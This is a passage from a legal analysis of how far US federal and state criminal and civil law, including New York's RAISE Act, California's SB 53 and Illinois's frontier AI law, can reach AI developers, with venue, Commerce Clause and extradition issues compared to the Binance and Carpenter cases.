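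The Bank Secrecy Act largely avoids the problem of extraterritoriality because it treats a financial institution as domestic with respect to what it does in the United States. Prosecutors could therefore present Binance's American business as domestic conduct. Congress could regulate AI companies in the same way, but it would be safer to put "wherever located" in the statute. FinCEN put that phrase in a regulation, and the presumption against extraterritoriality depends on what Congress has said.

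The presumption also affects the company in the original example, which runs some of its machines in Ireland. If the crime is approving the model, the Irish machines don't matter, because the approval took place in San Francisco. If the crime is only operating the model, the answers sent from Ireland to Paris involve conduct abroad. Unless Congress has said that the law applies abroad, the company could argue that it doesn't cover those answers. The prosecutor would then have to show that the executives operate the Irish machines from California.

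### Where the trial would be

The Constitution lets Congress choose the place of trial for crimes committed outside any state. Congress has had a rule for these cases since 1790, and it is now section 3238 of the federal criminal code. The trial takes place in the district where the offender is arrested or first brought. If neither has happened, prosecutors can file charges in the district of the offender's last known American residence or, if none is known, in the District of Columbia. O'Neill explains in *Extra Venues for Extraterritorial Crimes?* that "first brought" refers to someone who arrives in the United States already in custody.

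Congress could expressly apply its ban on unsafe approvals to foreign developers. If the FBI then arrested an executive of the Seoul company at a trade fair in Las Vegas, prosecutors could try her in Nevada, even if the company had no customers there. If South Korea extradited her on a flight to Virginia, they could try her in Virginia. Prosecutors could thus try a foreign executive almost anywhere, which would restore much of the choice they lost in *Abouammo*. An American executive who approved a model in San Francisco could still insist on a trial there.

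Courts disagree about whether section 3238 applies to crimes committed partly abroad and partly in the United States. O'Neill found in 2013 that most courts applied it. In *United States v. Levy Auto Parts of Canada* (1986), for example, the defendants had conspired to violate arms export law. Twenty-four of the 26 acts listed in the charge took place abroad and the other two in Michigan, but the Fourth Circuit allowed a trial in eastern Virginia, where agents had arrested one of the conspirators. The Ninth Circuit, by contrast, does not apply the section to a crime that began in the United States and continued abroad, and one appeals court had refused to apply it if any of the criminal conduct was domestic.

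Under a ban on providing access, the Seoul company's offence would begin abroad and arguably continue in New York. On the majority view, prosecutors could bring the case either in New York or in the place of arrest. On the strictest view, they could not bring it in the place of arrest if some of the conduct occurred in the United States, which is what they would have to prove to overcome the presumption against extraterritoriality.

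### How much connection is enough

The Congressional Research Service notes that even a clear statute must satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Many courts ask whether the defendant has enough of a connection with the United States that prosecution there would not be arbitrary or unfair, but they disagree on how strong the connection must be. Binance's connection was obvious. Zhao admitted knowing that the exchange served Americans and therefore had to register, and the company made more than $1.6 billion in profit from trading by American users.

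The Seoul company has a substantial connection to the United States if it signs contracts with New York firms and bills them every month. It would struggle to claim that it was surprised American law applied. A single customer who gave a false address would be much weaker evidence of a connection, especially if the company closed the account when it found out.

The words "in substantial part" raise a similar question of degree, because they could refer to the American share of a company's business or to the amount of business it does in America. Binance met both tests, since its most valuable American customers at times produced 15 to 20% of its transaction fees. An AI company with 200 million users, one million of them American, would have a large American business, but Americans would be only 0.5% of its users. A criminal law should specify which measure counts, preferably with a threshold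 for users or revenue.

### Users the company tried to exclude

Suppose the Seoul company tries to keep out American customers by rejecting American IP addresses and payment cards, but a student in New York gets access with a VPN and a cousin's Korean card. Under a strict liability offence, which requires no proof of intent or knowledge, the company could still be guilty of supplying the student. The basic food and drug misdemeanour is a strict liability offence, so a legislature that copied it would risk that result.

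The exchange prosecutions did not go that far. The Bank Secrecy Act charges required wilfulness, and under section 1960 the defendant must knowingly run the business but need not know that a state requires a licence. In both the BitMEX and Binance cases, the government relied on evidence that executives knew about their American customers and helped some of them stay.

An effective block could therefore keep the Seoul company's American business too small to be "substantial", in which case the duty would never arise. It would also be evidence that any violation was not wilful, and it would weaken the claim of a sufficient connection. Neither exchange case tested this defence, because staff at both exchanges helped customers evade the blocks.

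A sham block, however, may be worse than none. The BitMEX prosecutors cited the founders' efforts to look exempt from American rules as proof that they knew the rules applied. The failures at both exchanges suggest that a company making a genuine effort would have to check location more than once, look at payment details and ownership as well as IP addresses, close accounts that its own reports showed to be American, and know who its resellers' customers were. Anthropic already looks beyond location when it excludes businesses owned by companies from unsupported places.

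A legislature could write the defence into the law by excusing a developer that took reasonable steps to exclude a country's users and promptly cut off any it found. The developer could be required to prove this, since it holds the records. That would answer most of the fairness objection without excusing a company that put up a notice but kept selling to those users.

The defence fits money laundering better than AI. A few people who evade an exchange's controls do limited harm, because the harm depends largely on how much money they move, but one person with a dangerous enough model might do enormous harm. Denying the company a defence would not remove that danger, because someone in Seoul could use the model to attack computers in New York without any American opening an account. To punish a foreign developer for creating that risk, Congress would have to apply the offence expressly to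 releases abroad, and prosecutors would have to show a sufficient connection with the United States that did not depend on American customers.

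## New York, California and Illinois: the in-state triggers of frontier AI laws

A Seoul company with customers in Manhattan has to consider New York law, which the state's attorney general enforces, as well as federal law. New York, California and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier AI developers. Long passages of the three laws are nearly identical, but they differ in the territorial trigger, the wording that specifies which link with the state brings a company or a model under the law.

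None of the laws makes it a crime to deploy an unsafe model. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put most of the duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. If a developer fails to meet these duties, the state attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million. In New York and Illinois, the maximum rises to $3 million for a repeat violation.

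The laws don't require a model to pass any particular test, so they would penalise the example company's release only indirectly. If the company had committed in its framework not to release a model that failed a test, the release would violate the framework, which each law penalises.

The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025 after negotiating an amendment with lawmakers, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the whole text and dropped the ban.

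### Three laws, three triggers

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Section 1425 limits the law to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software.

This trigger depends on the model, and once a model is covered, the company's duties apply wherever the model is used. Once New Yorkers can use the example company's model, the company must report a critical safety incident involving it within 72 hours, even if the incident happens in Seoul. If the company also keeps a more capable model for its own staff in San Francisco, and nobody trains or runs it in New York, the law does not cover that model, although it might be the more dangerous of the two.

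California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and contains no such clause, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its only reference to a company's local links concerns whistleblowers, who may seek a court order in any county where the violation occurred or where the employer "resides or transacts business". This provision sets out where an employee can file but does not define which developers the law covers.

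California courts would fill the gap with their own presumption, much like the federal one, that a state statute does not apply to conduct outside the state. This presumption does little to help a company based in California. In *Diamond Multimedia v. Superior Court* (1999), the California Supreme Court let investors from other states sue under California's securities law because the alleged manipulation had taken place in California. By the same reasoning, SB 53 covers the example company's decisions in San Francisco whether its users are in Fresno or Paris. The law's requirements for the Seoul company are less clear, because it makes its decisions in Korea and only has customers in California.

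Illinois's governor signed its law on 6 July 2026, and it is the first of the three to require annual independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses territorial language only in section 18. From 1 January 2027, that section requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee if it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State". New York has an almost identical filing rule in addition to its general clause.

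The rest of the Illinois law has no territorial limit. Read literally, it requires every large frontier developer in the world to send an Illinois agency a quarterly summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. The Seoul company would have to send these summaries even if it had never had a customer in Illinois. A court would almost certainly refuse to read the law that way. In *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), the Illinois Supreme Court held that the state's consumer fraud law covers only transactions that occur "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. The fraud law therefore did not cover customers who had bought insurance and had their cars repaired elsewhere, even though State Farm has its headquarters in Illinois and had made the disputed company policy there.

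Illinois and California might therefore treat an in-state headquarters differently. If the example company moved to Chicago, *Avery* would give it an argument it lacks in San Francisco, that state law does not cover what it supplies to people in Paris.

### Servers, users or both

The New York trigger does not specify whether a model is "operating in part" in the state when a machine there runs it, when a person there uses it, or in either case. The grammar supports the first reading, because section 1425 describes the model as operating, and a model operates where a computer performs its calculations. Courts also prefer to give each word in a list its own meaning. If "operating" meant answering New Yorkers, it would add almost nothing to "deployed", which already covers making the model available to them.

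On that reading, "in part" covers a model that runs mostly elsewhere. Suppose the example company rented some machines in Buffalo to handle overflow from Virginia. A request from Paris that went to Buffalo would bring the model within New York's law, even if the company had no customers in the state. A developer that hosts its model through Amazon might not know this had happened, because Amazon's service chooses where each request goes.

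An attorney general who wanted the broader reading could point to AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's computer. If an agent opens files, sends emails and makes purchases on a computer in a Manhattan office, it would be natural to say that it operates in New York, even though the model behind it runs in Virginia. The argument is weaker for a chatbot, which only displays text on a screen in New York.

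The dispute over what "operating" means will not matter for most companies, because "deployed" already covers a model with New York users. It matters for a company that has machines in the state but no users there, or that can deny having deployed the model there.

### When the only customers are software firms

Suppose the example company closes its consumer service and sells only API access, and one customer, a software firm in Manhattan, builds the model into a tool for accountants. The firm is a third party, and combining the model with other software is one of the uses in the definition of "deploy". The company could argue, as it would in a dispute over venue, that it makes the model available from San Francisco and Virginia. But the law requires only that the deployment be partly in New York, and a New York customer is probably enough, since the penalty is civil and a court therefore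 has less reason to read the words narrowly.

If the software firm is in Chicago and its accountants are in New York, the example company has no contract with anyone in New York and may not know where the accountants are. Section 1425 covers models "deployed" in New York without specifying who must deploy them, so the attorney general could argue that the Chicago firm deployed the model in that state. The filing rule is narrower because it applies only to a large developer that itself develops, deploys or operates the model in New York. The example company might therefore have to publish its framework under New York's law but not file a disclosure statement.

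New York's definition of "deploy" excludes access given primarily for evaluation, so a company does not deploy a model in the state by giving a safety laboratory in Brooklyn early access to test it.

| The company's only link with the state | New York's general clause | California | Illinois's filing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It trains the model there | Covered, as "developed" | Text silent, but conduct in the state is probably enough | Covered |
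| It runs the model there for users elsewhere | Covered, as "operating" | Text silent, and the link is weaker | Covered |
| API customers are there | Probably covered, as "deployed" | Text silent, and unclear | Probably covered |
| Only a reseller's users are there | Arguable | Text silent, and weaker still | Weak, because the developer itself must deploy or operate |

### "Doing business in this state"

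Other AI laws base their coverage on the company instead of the model. Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination (unfair treatment by automated decisions about matters such as jobs or loans) applied to developers and deployers "doing business in this state". Colorado had repealed that law by July 2026, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

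Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), in force since 1 January 2026, covers anyone who promotes, advertises or conducts business in Texas, produces a product or service that Texas residents use, or develops or deploys an AI system there. The example company meets the last condition because it trains its model in Texas. If the accountants lived in Dallas, their use of the model through a reseller would also bring the company under the law, which does not require a developer to deal with users directly. However, TRAIGA mainly prohibits developing or deploying AI for specified harmful purposes, such as encouraging suicide or crime, so the failed safety test would not in itself be a violation.

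The phrase "doing business" also came up in the debate over SB 1047, a more demanding California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. OpenAI argued that the bill might drive companies out of California. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that moving would achieve nothing, because the bill applied to companies doing business in California wherever they were based. He answered the threat to relocate effectively, but he also conceded that the bill would govern safety decisions made in other states, which is the main constitutional objection to such laws.

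Courts and legislatures define "doing business" differently for different purposes. For corporate tax, a company does business in California if its sales there exceed a threshold, originally $500,000 and since adjusted for inflation, even if it has no office there. But an out-of-state company does not have to register with California if it trades with Californians only through interstate or foreign commerce. The Seoul company could therefore sell $10 million of API access a year to firms in Los Angeles and owe California tax without having to register.

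For civil lawsuits, Texas treats an outside company as doing business in the state if it makes a contract with a Texas resident that either side is to perform at least partly in Texas. An API subscription that a firm in Austin uses in its own office would easily qualify. The US Supreme Court has also given less weight to physical presence. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), it let South Dakota require online retailers with no physical presence there to collect sales tax if they had more than $100,000 in sales or 200 transactions a year in the state.

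In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the Ninth Circuit considered a company that reaches consumers through other businesses, as an API developer does. Shopify, a Canadian company, processes payments for online shops. A Californian who had bought clothes from one of those shops sued Shopify for putting tracking software on his phone, and the court held that he could sue in California because Shopify knew his phone was there. The decision concerns a court's power over a defendant, so it doesn't define "doing business", but it suggests that a developer that can tell where an app's users are would have trouble arguing that its only customer was a software firm in Chicago.

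A law that covers everyone "doing business" in New York could apply to a model that nobody in New York can use. For example, the Seoul company might sell New Yorkers an old, harmless model and offer its new one only in Korea, and the law could still cover the new one. New York's own clause avoids this problem because its test applies to each model separately. However, a rule based on the company is better at covering a developer's internal models, which may be dangerous before any customer sees them.

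### Adding a prison sentence to the same words

A state that attached a criminal penalty to one of these triggers would have to choose carefully which clause to copy. Section 1425 limits the law to a class of models, so a model's link with New York would probably be a circumstance element. Suppose New York made it a crime to approve the release of an unsafe model that is "deployed in part in New York State". The approval would still take place in San Francisco, and the New York users would be a fact about the model, as the drug money in *Cabrales* was a fact about the laundering. State courts do not have to follow the federal venue cases, but a defence lawyer would use the same reasoning to argue that the crime did not occur in New York.

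The filing rule is a much better template. It forbids developers from deploying a model in whole or in part in New York without a disclosure statement. If the legislature applied the same wording to models that had failed a safety test, it would create a crime of deploying an unsafe model in New York. The place would be part of the forbidden conduct, so proving the offence would also prove that some of it happened in the state.

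Criminal courts would also be less willing to overlook loose wording. New York's daily fine of $1,000 for failing to file applies to a company that deploys or operates a model "in part" in the state, but the provision omits "in whole". In a civil case, a judge would probably treat the omission as a drafting error and fine a company that did everything in New York. In a criminal case, the defendant could invoke the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a penal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule would also help a company that disputed whether having users in the state counts as "operating" there.

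The legislature would also have to decide whether the defendant must know about the link with the state. If Amazon's routing sent one afternoon's traffic to Buffalo without the developer's knowledge, a civil penalty for failing to file would be harsh but small, while a prison sentence would be hard to defend. However the offence is worded, a New York prosecutor would need extradition to bring an executive from California to trial.

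### The objection that one state governs the others

Courts have long held that Congress's power over commerce between the states limits what states may do even when Congress has not acted, a limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause. It mainly stops states from favouring their own businesses, but opponents of state AI laws rely on another strand, which bars a state from controlling commerce outside its borders. They argue that New York's law dictates how executives in San Francisco manage a model that engineers trained in Texas, and that all fifty states could impose different rules in the same way.

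*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made that argument much harder to win. California's Proposition 12 bans the sale in the state of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, or from the offspring of sows kept that way. Californians eat a great deal of pork and import nearly all of it, so the burden of changing barns fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that many state laws have such effects in a connected national market, and that the older cases the producers cited were about states protecting their own firms or consumers at the expense of those in other states.

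New York can defend its law on the same ground. The law sets conditions for models deployed or operated in New York, as California set conditions for pork sold in California, and a company that dislikes the conditions can stay out of the state. The decision also helps defend a criminal version of the law, because selling forbidden pork is a misdemeanour that can bring up to 180 days in jail. The crime is the sale, which happens in California, rather than the farmer's choice of pen in Iowa.

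*Ross* left two openings for a challenger. One comes from *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), which Gorsuch distinguished. In that case, the Court struck down an Illinois law that let a state official block company takeovers even if none of the shareholders lived in Illinois. Four justices objected that the law directly regulated transactions wholly outside the state. Read literally, Illinois's AI law has the same defect, because it requires quarterly summaries from developers that have no link with Illinois. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York's scope clause, which California's law lacks, could protect New York's law from this kind of challenge.

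Opponents could also challenge the laws under a balancing test, which allows a court to strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Six justices in *Ross* accepted that courts may still use this test. The burden of the three laws looks light, because a developer can write one framework and publish it once. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a national standard in practice, since developers will deploy their models in those states and everywhere else. After *Ross*, a state's influence on the national market does not make its law invalid, though opponents could still argue that Congress should set any national standard.

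A criminal ban on unsafe deployment would be easier to attack on this ground. A pork producer can keep a separate herd for California. An AI developer can refuse accounts with New York addresses, but if it faced prison for each New Yorker who got through, it might withhold the model from the whole country. This risk is real, since Anthropic responded to the order about foreign nationals in June 2026 by switching two models off for everyone. The state would answer that preventing mass deaths is a far greater local benefit than improving conditions for pigs.

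### What Washington has done so far

Congress can end the argument by passing a federal law that preempts, or overrides, the state laws. California's SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, though that would be true without the clause.

In December 2025 President Trump, without waiting for Congress, signed an executive order to discourage state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them on grounds that included their regulation of interstate commerce. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that six months later states were increasingly passing such laws anyway. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, contends that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's AI law. It has contested every federal attempt to do so since that December, according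 to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. However, an agency can sometimes preempt state law through a regulation, but only if Congress has given it the power to make that regulation.

Two drafts in Congress would override state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published one on 4 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

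The word "development" would also cause a dispute. New York could argue that it lost its power over models developed in the state but kept its power over those deployed or operated there. Developers would reply that a law requiring a risk framework regulates development whatever its scope clause covers, particularly since the federal draft addresses the same risks. If New York won, Texas could not regulate a training cluster within its borders, but states that only have users could still regulate the finished model.

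Senate negotiators were working on a broader draft in September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Neither draft appears to have become law by the end of November 2026.

In August, the Justice Department filed in support of a challenge by xAI, the developer of Grok, to Minnesota's ban on AI nudification, while a federal judge considered whether to suspend the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). No one appears to have brought a similar suit against the three frontier laws by early December. New York's and Illinois's laws had not yet taken effect, and some of the companies best placed to sue may not want to. An analysis for the California State Assembly, for example, lists Anthropic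 among the supporters of SB 53.

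## The Carpenter indictment: a state prosecutes a supplier in another state

A New York prosecutor who charged the example company's executives would have to show that New York can punish people for what they did in California, and then get them to New York. Louisiana is trying to do both in a case about abortion pills. On 31 January 2025 a grand jury in West Baton Rouge Parish indicted Margaret Carpenter, a doctor in New York, and a Louisiana mother. According to JURIST's *New York doctor and Louisiana mother indicted for enabling minor's abortion* (2025), prosecutors allege that the mother ordered mifepristone online from Carpenter to give to her daughter, who took it.

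According to the Louisiana Governor's Office, the charge is criminal abortion by means of abortion-inducing drugs, committed on or about 5 April 2024. The statute punishes anyone who knowingly causes an abortion by providing a pregnant woman with such a drug, so the conduct element is providing the drug and the result element is the abortion. Prosecutors say the order came from Louisiana, the prescription came from New York, and the abortion occurred in Louisiana.

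An AI developer could easily be in Carpenter's position. She stayed in a state that allows what she did and served a customer in a state that forbids it.

### New York's refusal and the shield laws

Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, signed a request for Carpenter's extradition, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, refused it in February 2025. ABA Journal's *New York won't comply with extradition of abortion provider, governor says* explains that New York law forbids state and local officials to cooperate with other states' authorities over health care that is legal in New York. This is a shield law, which protects people in a state from legal action elsewhere over conduct the state permits. Section 570.17 of New York's Criminal Procedure Law bars the governor from recognising an extradition demand over reproductive health services lawfully performed in New York unless the other state alleges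 in writing that the accused was there at the time of the offence and then fled.

Texas also brought a civil suit against the same doctor. She did not respond, and a Texas judge ordered her to pay at least $100,000. In March 2025 a county clerk in New York refused to file the judgment. The Constitution generally requires states to honour each other's judgments, but Brookings' *Louisiana raises the stakes in the state abortion wars* predicts that the outcome will depend on an exception to that rule. Under *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), a state need not enforce another state's penal judgments. A fine payable to the New York attorney general under an AI law might face the same objection in a California court, although New York could collect it without California's help if the company had money in New York.

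Louisiana has since indicted a second doctor, Remy Coeytaux of California, for allegedly mailing abortion drugs into the state, WBRZ's *AG* (2026) reported in January 2026. *Lawmakers Look To Make Abortion Shield Laws Less Dependent on Who's Governor* (Fortiér, 2026) reports that California's law leaves extradition in such cases to the governor, and that Democrats there want protections that would survive a change of governor.

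Louisiana, Arkansas and Alabama asked the US Supreme Court in September 2026 to strike down the shield laws of New York, Massachusetts and California. Their *Motion for Leave to File Bill of Complaint* argues that the laws violate the duty to honour other states' laws and judgments, the equal sovereignty of the states and the dormant Commerce Clause, and that they amount to a public nuisance. The complaint cites an estimate that about 1,000 abortions a month in Louisiana use drugs from other states. California, Massachusetts and New York's *Brief in Opposition* (30 November 2026) responds that other courts can hear these disputes, that the plaintiff states have not adequately linked their injuries to the shield laws, and that the claims lack merit. The Court has not yet decided whether to take the case.

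The complaint objects to the shield laws' bars on extradition but does not list a claim under the Constitution's Extradition Clause. The omission fits the usual reading of the clause, which does not cover people who were never in the state that wants them. A ruling on the shield laws would not necessarily settle whether Louisiana may punish Carpenter. Daily Journal's *Post-Dobbs litigation to test federal extradition act enforcement powers* points out that this argument belongs in Louisiana's courts, and that a New York court considering extradition would never evaluate the merits of the charge.

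### Harm sent across a state line

The main precedent for Louisiana is *Strassheim v. Daily* (1911). Michigan charged Milton Daily, a Chicago businessman, with bribing a prison warden and selling the state used machinery as new. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a state may punish acts done outside it but "intended to produce and producing detrimental effects within it". Under this rule, the state may treat the person as though he had been present where the harm occurred, if it can get him into custody.

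The test requires that the defendant intended the harmful effect and that the effect happened. The Federalist Society published an argument that Louisiana has jurisdiction over Carpenter on this basis, because she allegedly sent the drug into Louisiana for use there in violation of its abortion laws. If prosecutors can prove the allegations, both requirements seem to be met from Louisiana's point of view.

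The word "detrimental" is harder to apply to Carpenter's case than to Daily's. Daily's fraud was a crime by any state's standards, but New York regards what Carpenter did as lawful medical care. Holmes didn't have to decide whose view counts when states disagree. Louisiana answers that it may define harm within its own borders, just as it may set its own drug laws. New York's supporters can reply that this gives the strictest state power over every doctor who treats patients online. AI developers have the same worry about the state with the strictest safety law.

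Many states set their jurisdiction rules by statute. Section 1.03(1)(a) of the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal codes, allows a conviction if either the conduct or the result that is an element of the offence occurs in the state. Louisiana would meet that test through the result, without having to argue that Carpenter's conduct reached the state.

The Code also protects people who acted lawfully at home. Under section 1.03(3), if the conduct took place in another state and would not have been an offence had its result occurred there, the prosecuting state can rely on a result within its borders only if the defendant caused it purposely or knowingly. That would not help Carpenter if she knew where the pills were going and what they were for, but it might help a developer a great deal. If an unsafe model injured someone in New York, and California had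 no equivalent crime, proof that the company had been reckless would not satisfy this section.

Section 20.20 of New York's Criminal Procedure Law lets the state prosecute if conduct in the state establishes an element of the offence, or if the offence requires a result that occurs there. The state can also prosecute conduct entirely outside its borders if the statute defining the offence "is designed to prevent the occurrence of a particular effect in this state" and the defendant intended that effect. This last provision goes further than *Strassheim* because the effect need not have occurred. New York prosecutors must prove territorial jurisdiction beyond a reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than federal prosecutors must meet for venue.

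### Who must be handed over

The Extradition Clause covers a person charged with "Treason, Felony, or other Crime, who shall flee from Justice" and is found in another state, which must deliver them on demand. "Other crime" includes misdemeanours, so the duty applies even to minor charges. The person's reason for leaving does not matter. Someone who committed a crime in Louisiana and then flew home to New York for work is a fugitive in the constitutional sense.

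For more than a century, nobody could force a governor to comply with another state's extradition demand. In *Kentucky v. Dennison* (1861), Ohio refused to surrender a free Black man whom Kentucky had charged with helping an enslaved woman escape. The Supreme Court held that Ohio had a duty to hand him over but that federal courts could not enforce it. The Court removed that limit in *Puerto Rico v. Branstad* (1987), and federal courts can now order a governor to surrender a fugitive. Lowens (2026) writes that before *Branstad* states let their governors refuse demands on grounds of fairness, and proposes that the states act together to restore that power.

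None of this helps Louisiana if Carpenter was in New York throughout. In *Hyatt v. Corkran* (1903), the Supreme Court held that a man who was not in Tennessee when the alleged crimes took place was not a fugitive from Tennessee, because he could not have fled a place where he had not been. Most states have filled this gap with a uniform law under which a governor "may" surrender someone whose act elsewhere intentionally resulted in a crime in the state making the demand. Surrender is then discretionary under state law, and New York's shield law removes that discretion for one kind of case. John Devlin, a law professor at Louisiana State University, told the LSU Reveille that much would depend on how broadly courts interpret *Branstad* when the accused never fled.

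The indictment may restrict where Carpenter can travel even if she is never tried. She has reason to avoid Louisiana, where the police could arrest her, and perhaps other states that would agree to send her there.

### Cavedon's case for strict borders

Some scholars think the Constitution itself limits what a state can punish. In *Federalism Limits on State Criminal Extraterritoriality*, Cavedon argues from history that states ordinarily cannot prosecute acts done beyond their borders. English courts once applied this principle so strictly that if a man was wounded in one county and died in another, neither county could try the killer for murder. American state courts then treated crime as local too, and Virginia was the only exception Cavedon found. In 1799, for example, North Carolina's highest court struck down a law against counterfeiting in neighbouring states, partly because those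 states might otherwise punish North Carolinians for what they did at home.

The Constitution does not state this rule expressly. Cavedon argues that it is implicit in the federal structure, like the rule that Congress cannot commandeer state officials, and that a century of consistent practice settled any doubt. He allows three exceptions:

- A state may prosecute a crime that takes place partly within its borders, or a distinct crime that the defendant commits there afterwards.
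- It may protect certain special interests from outside, such as its elections, its government and property within the state.
- It may prosecute some acts committed outside every American state, for instance on the high seas.

Two old cases that Cavedon discusses are useful for thinking about AI. In 1860, Michigan's highest court considered a shooting on a ship in Canadian waters. The victim died in Michigan, so Michigan could try the killer for murder. If the victim had survived, the crime would have been only an assault, completed in Ontario, and Michigan could not have prosecuted it. In *Beattie v. State* (1904), the Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Missouri man who had let his cattle roam. Letting them loose was lawful in Missouri, and Arkansas could not punish him for doing so there even if he knew they would probably wander into Arkansas. Cavedon calls that decision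 borderline because the cattle were an immediate threat to Arkansas property.

His theory does not protect Carpenter. He thinks a state cannot prosecute its residents for abortions they obtain in another state, but he thinks sending abortion drugs into a state could be part of a continuing crime there. He notes that the law generally treats an online medical consultation as taking place where the patient is. He leaves open whether shield laws or other constitutional rules might still stop such a prosecution.

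The best argument against Cavedon is that old judicial practice does not amount to a constitutional prohibition. The nineteenth-century courts may have been applying only common law, which legislatures can change, as Parliament did when it allowed a murder trial in the county where the victim died. The Supreme Court has never applied the Constitution's two clauses on the place of federal trials to state prosecutions. It has also confined one of Cavedon's main precedents, *Nielsen v. Oregon* (1909), to its unusual facts. That decision stopped Oregon from punishing a man for fishing under a Washington licence on the Washington side of the Columbia River. And if long practice can settle the Constitution's meaning, decades of statutes like New York's and the Model Penal Code's should count too.

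The two sides also read *Strassheim* differently. Cavedon stresses that Daily defrauded the state of Michigan itself and carried out part of the scheme there. Mark Rosen, a law professor whom Cavedon criticises, cites the case to support a presumption that states have power beyond their borders. Holmes's sentence favours Rosen because it is broad and not limited to crimes against a government. But the Court did not need so broad a rule to decide Daily's case, and it has not used that rule to let one state punish what another deliberately permits.

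### An unsafe-deployment misdemeanour

New York could make it a misdemeanour to deploy a model that had failed a required safety test, with no need to prove intent or injury. *Strassheim* fits this crime badly because the example company intended New Yorkers to use the model but did not intend to harm them, and no harm has followed. The company's position is like that of the gunman whose victim survives. A prosecutor might argue that exposing people to danger is itself a detrimental effect, but Holmes described a state "punishing the cause of the harm", and here there is only a risk so far.

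Removing intent from the offence would also do little to help prosecute a developer in San Francisco, although it would make the crime easy to prove against one in Buffalo. To establish jurisdiction in the San Francisco case, a prosecutor who relied on *Strassheim*, or on the part of section 20.20 about intended effects, would still have to prove intent.

| Rule | Louisiana's charge against Carpenter | New York misdemeanour, nobody hurt |
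|---|---|---|
| *Strassheim* | Alleged effect both intended and produced in Louisiana | Harm neither intended nor produced |
| Model Penal Code, conduct or result | Result in Louisiana | No result, so New York needs conduct there |
| Section 20.20, intended effect | Not applicable, as this is New York's rule | Met only if the effect the law aims to prevent is one the company intended |
| Duty to extradite | None if she was never there | None unless an executive acted in New York |

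The prosecutor would do better to avoid *Strassheim* and argue, as in the federal venue cases, that part of the conduct happened in New York. The success of that argument again depends on the verb the legislature chooses to define the crime.

New York could also define the effect more carefully. If the statute's stated purpose were to keep New Yorkers from being given access to a model that had failed its test, the company would have intended that effect, provided it knew about the test. Or New York could follow Section 1.03(1)(f) of the Model Penal Code, which lets a state expressly prohibit conduct outside its borders if the conduct bears a reasonable relation to a legitimate state interest and the defendant knows or should know that it is likely to affect that interest. The executives who ignored the test would find it hard to deny that they should have known. Cavedon thinks this provision,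 read liberally, exceeds what the Constitution allows, so a company would have a serious objection to a prosecution that relied on it alone.

Extradition raises the intent problem again. California's governor may surrender an executive whose act in San Francisco intentionally resulted in a crime in New York. The executive's lawyers would say that a strict-liability charge doesn't allege an intentional crime. The prosecutor would answer that she meant to serve New Yorkers, and that serving them was the crime. The governor could refuse extradition either way, and might well do so if the executive ran one of California's largest employers.

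A business trip to New York could change this. Holmes also held in *Strassheim* that someone who takes a material step towards a crime in one state, then leaves and finishes it elsewhere, is a fugitive once the crime is complete. If the executive flew to Manhattan to sign up a bank as the model's first customer, New York could argue that she took a material step there. California would then have a duty to hand her over, and a federal court could enforce that duty under *Branstad*. An executive who approved the release by video from home would be much safer from extradition than a colleague who signed contracts in New York.

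New York might not need the executives, because it could charge the company, as Louisiana charged Carpenter's company, and summon it through an agent in the state. A court can fine a company but not imprison it, and a company that wants to keep its New York customers has a strong reason to appear.

### Florida, Virginia and Oregon

Florida has come closest to using state criminal law against a large AI developer. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, expanded an investigation of OpenAI to consider possible criminal charges. He filed a civil suit on 1 June 2026, and in September sought an order in that case to stop OpenAI's development. WFSU files its story, *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026), under the subject of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University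 in Tallahassee, which appears to be the link with Florida.

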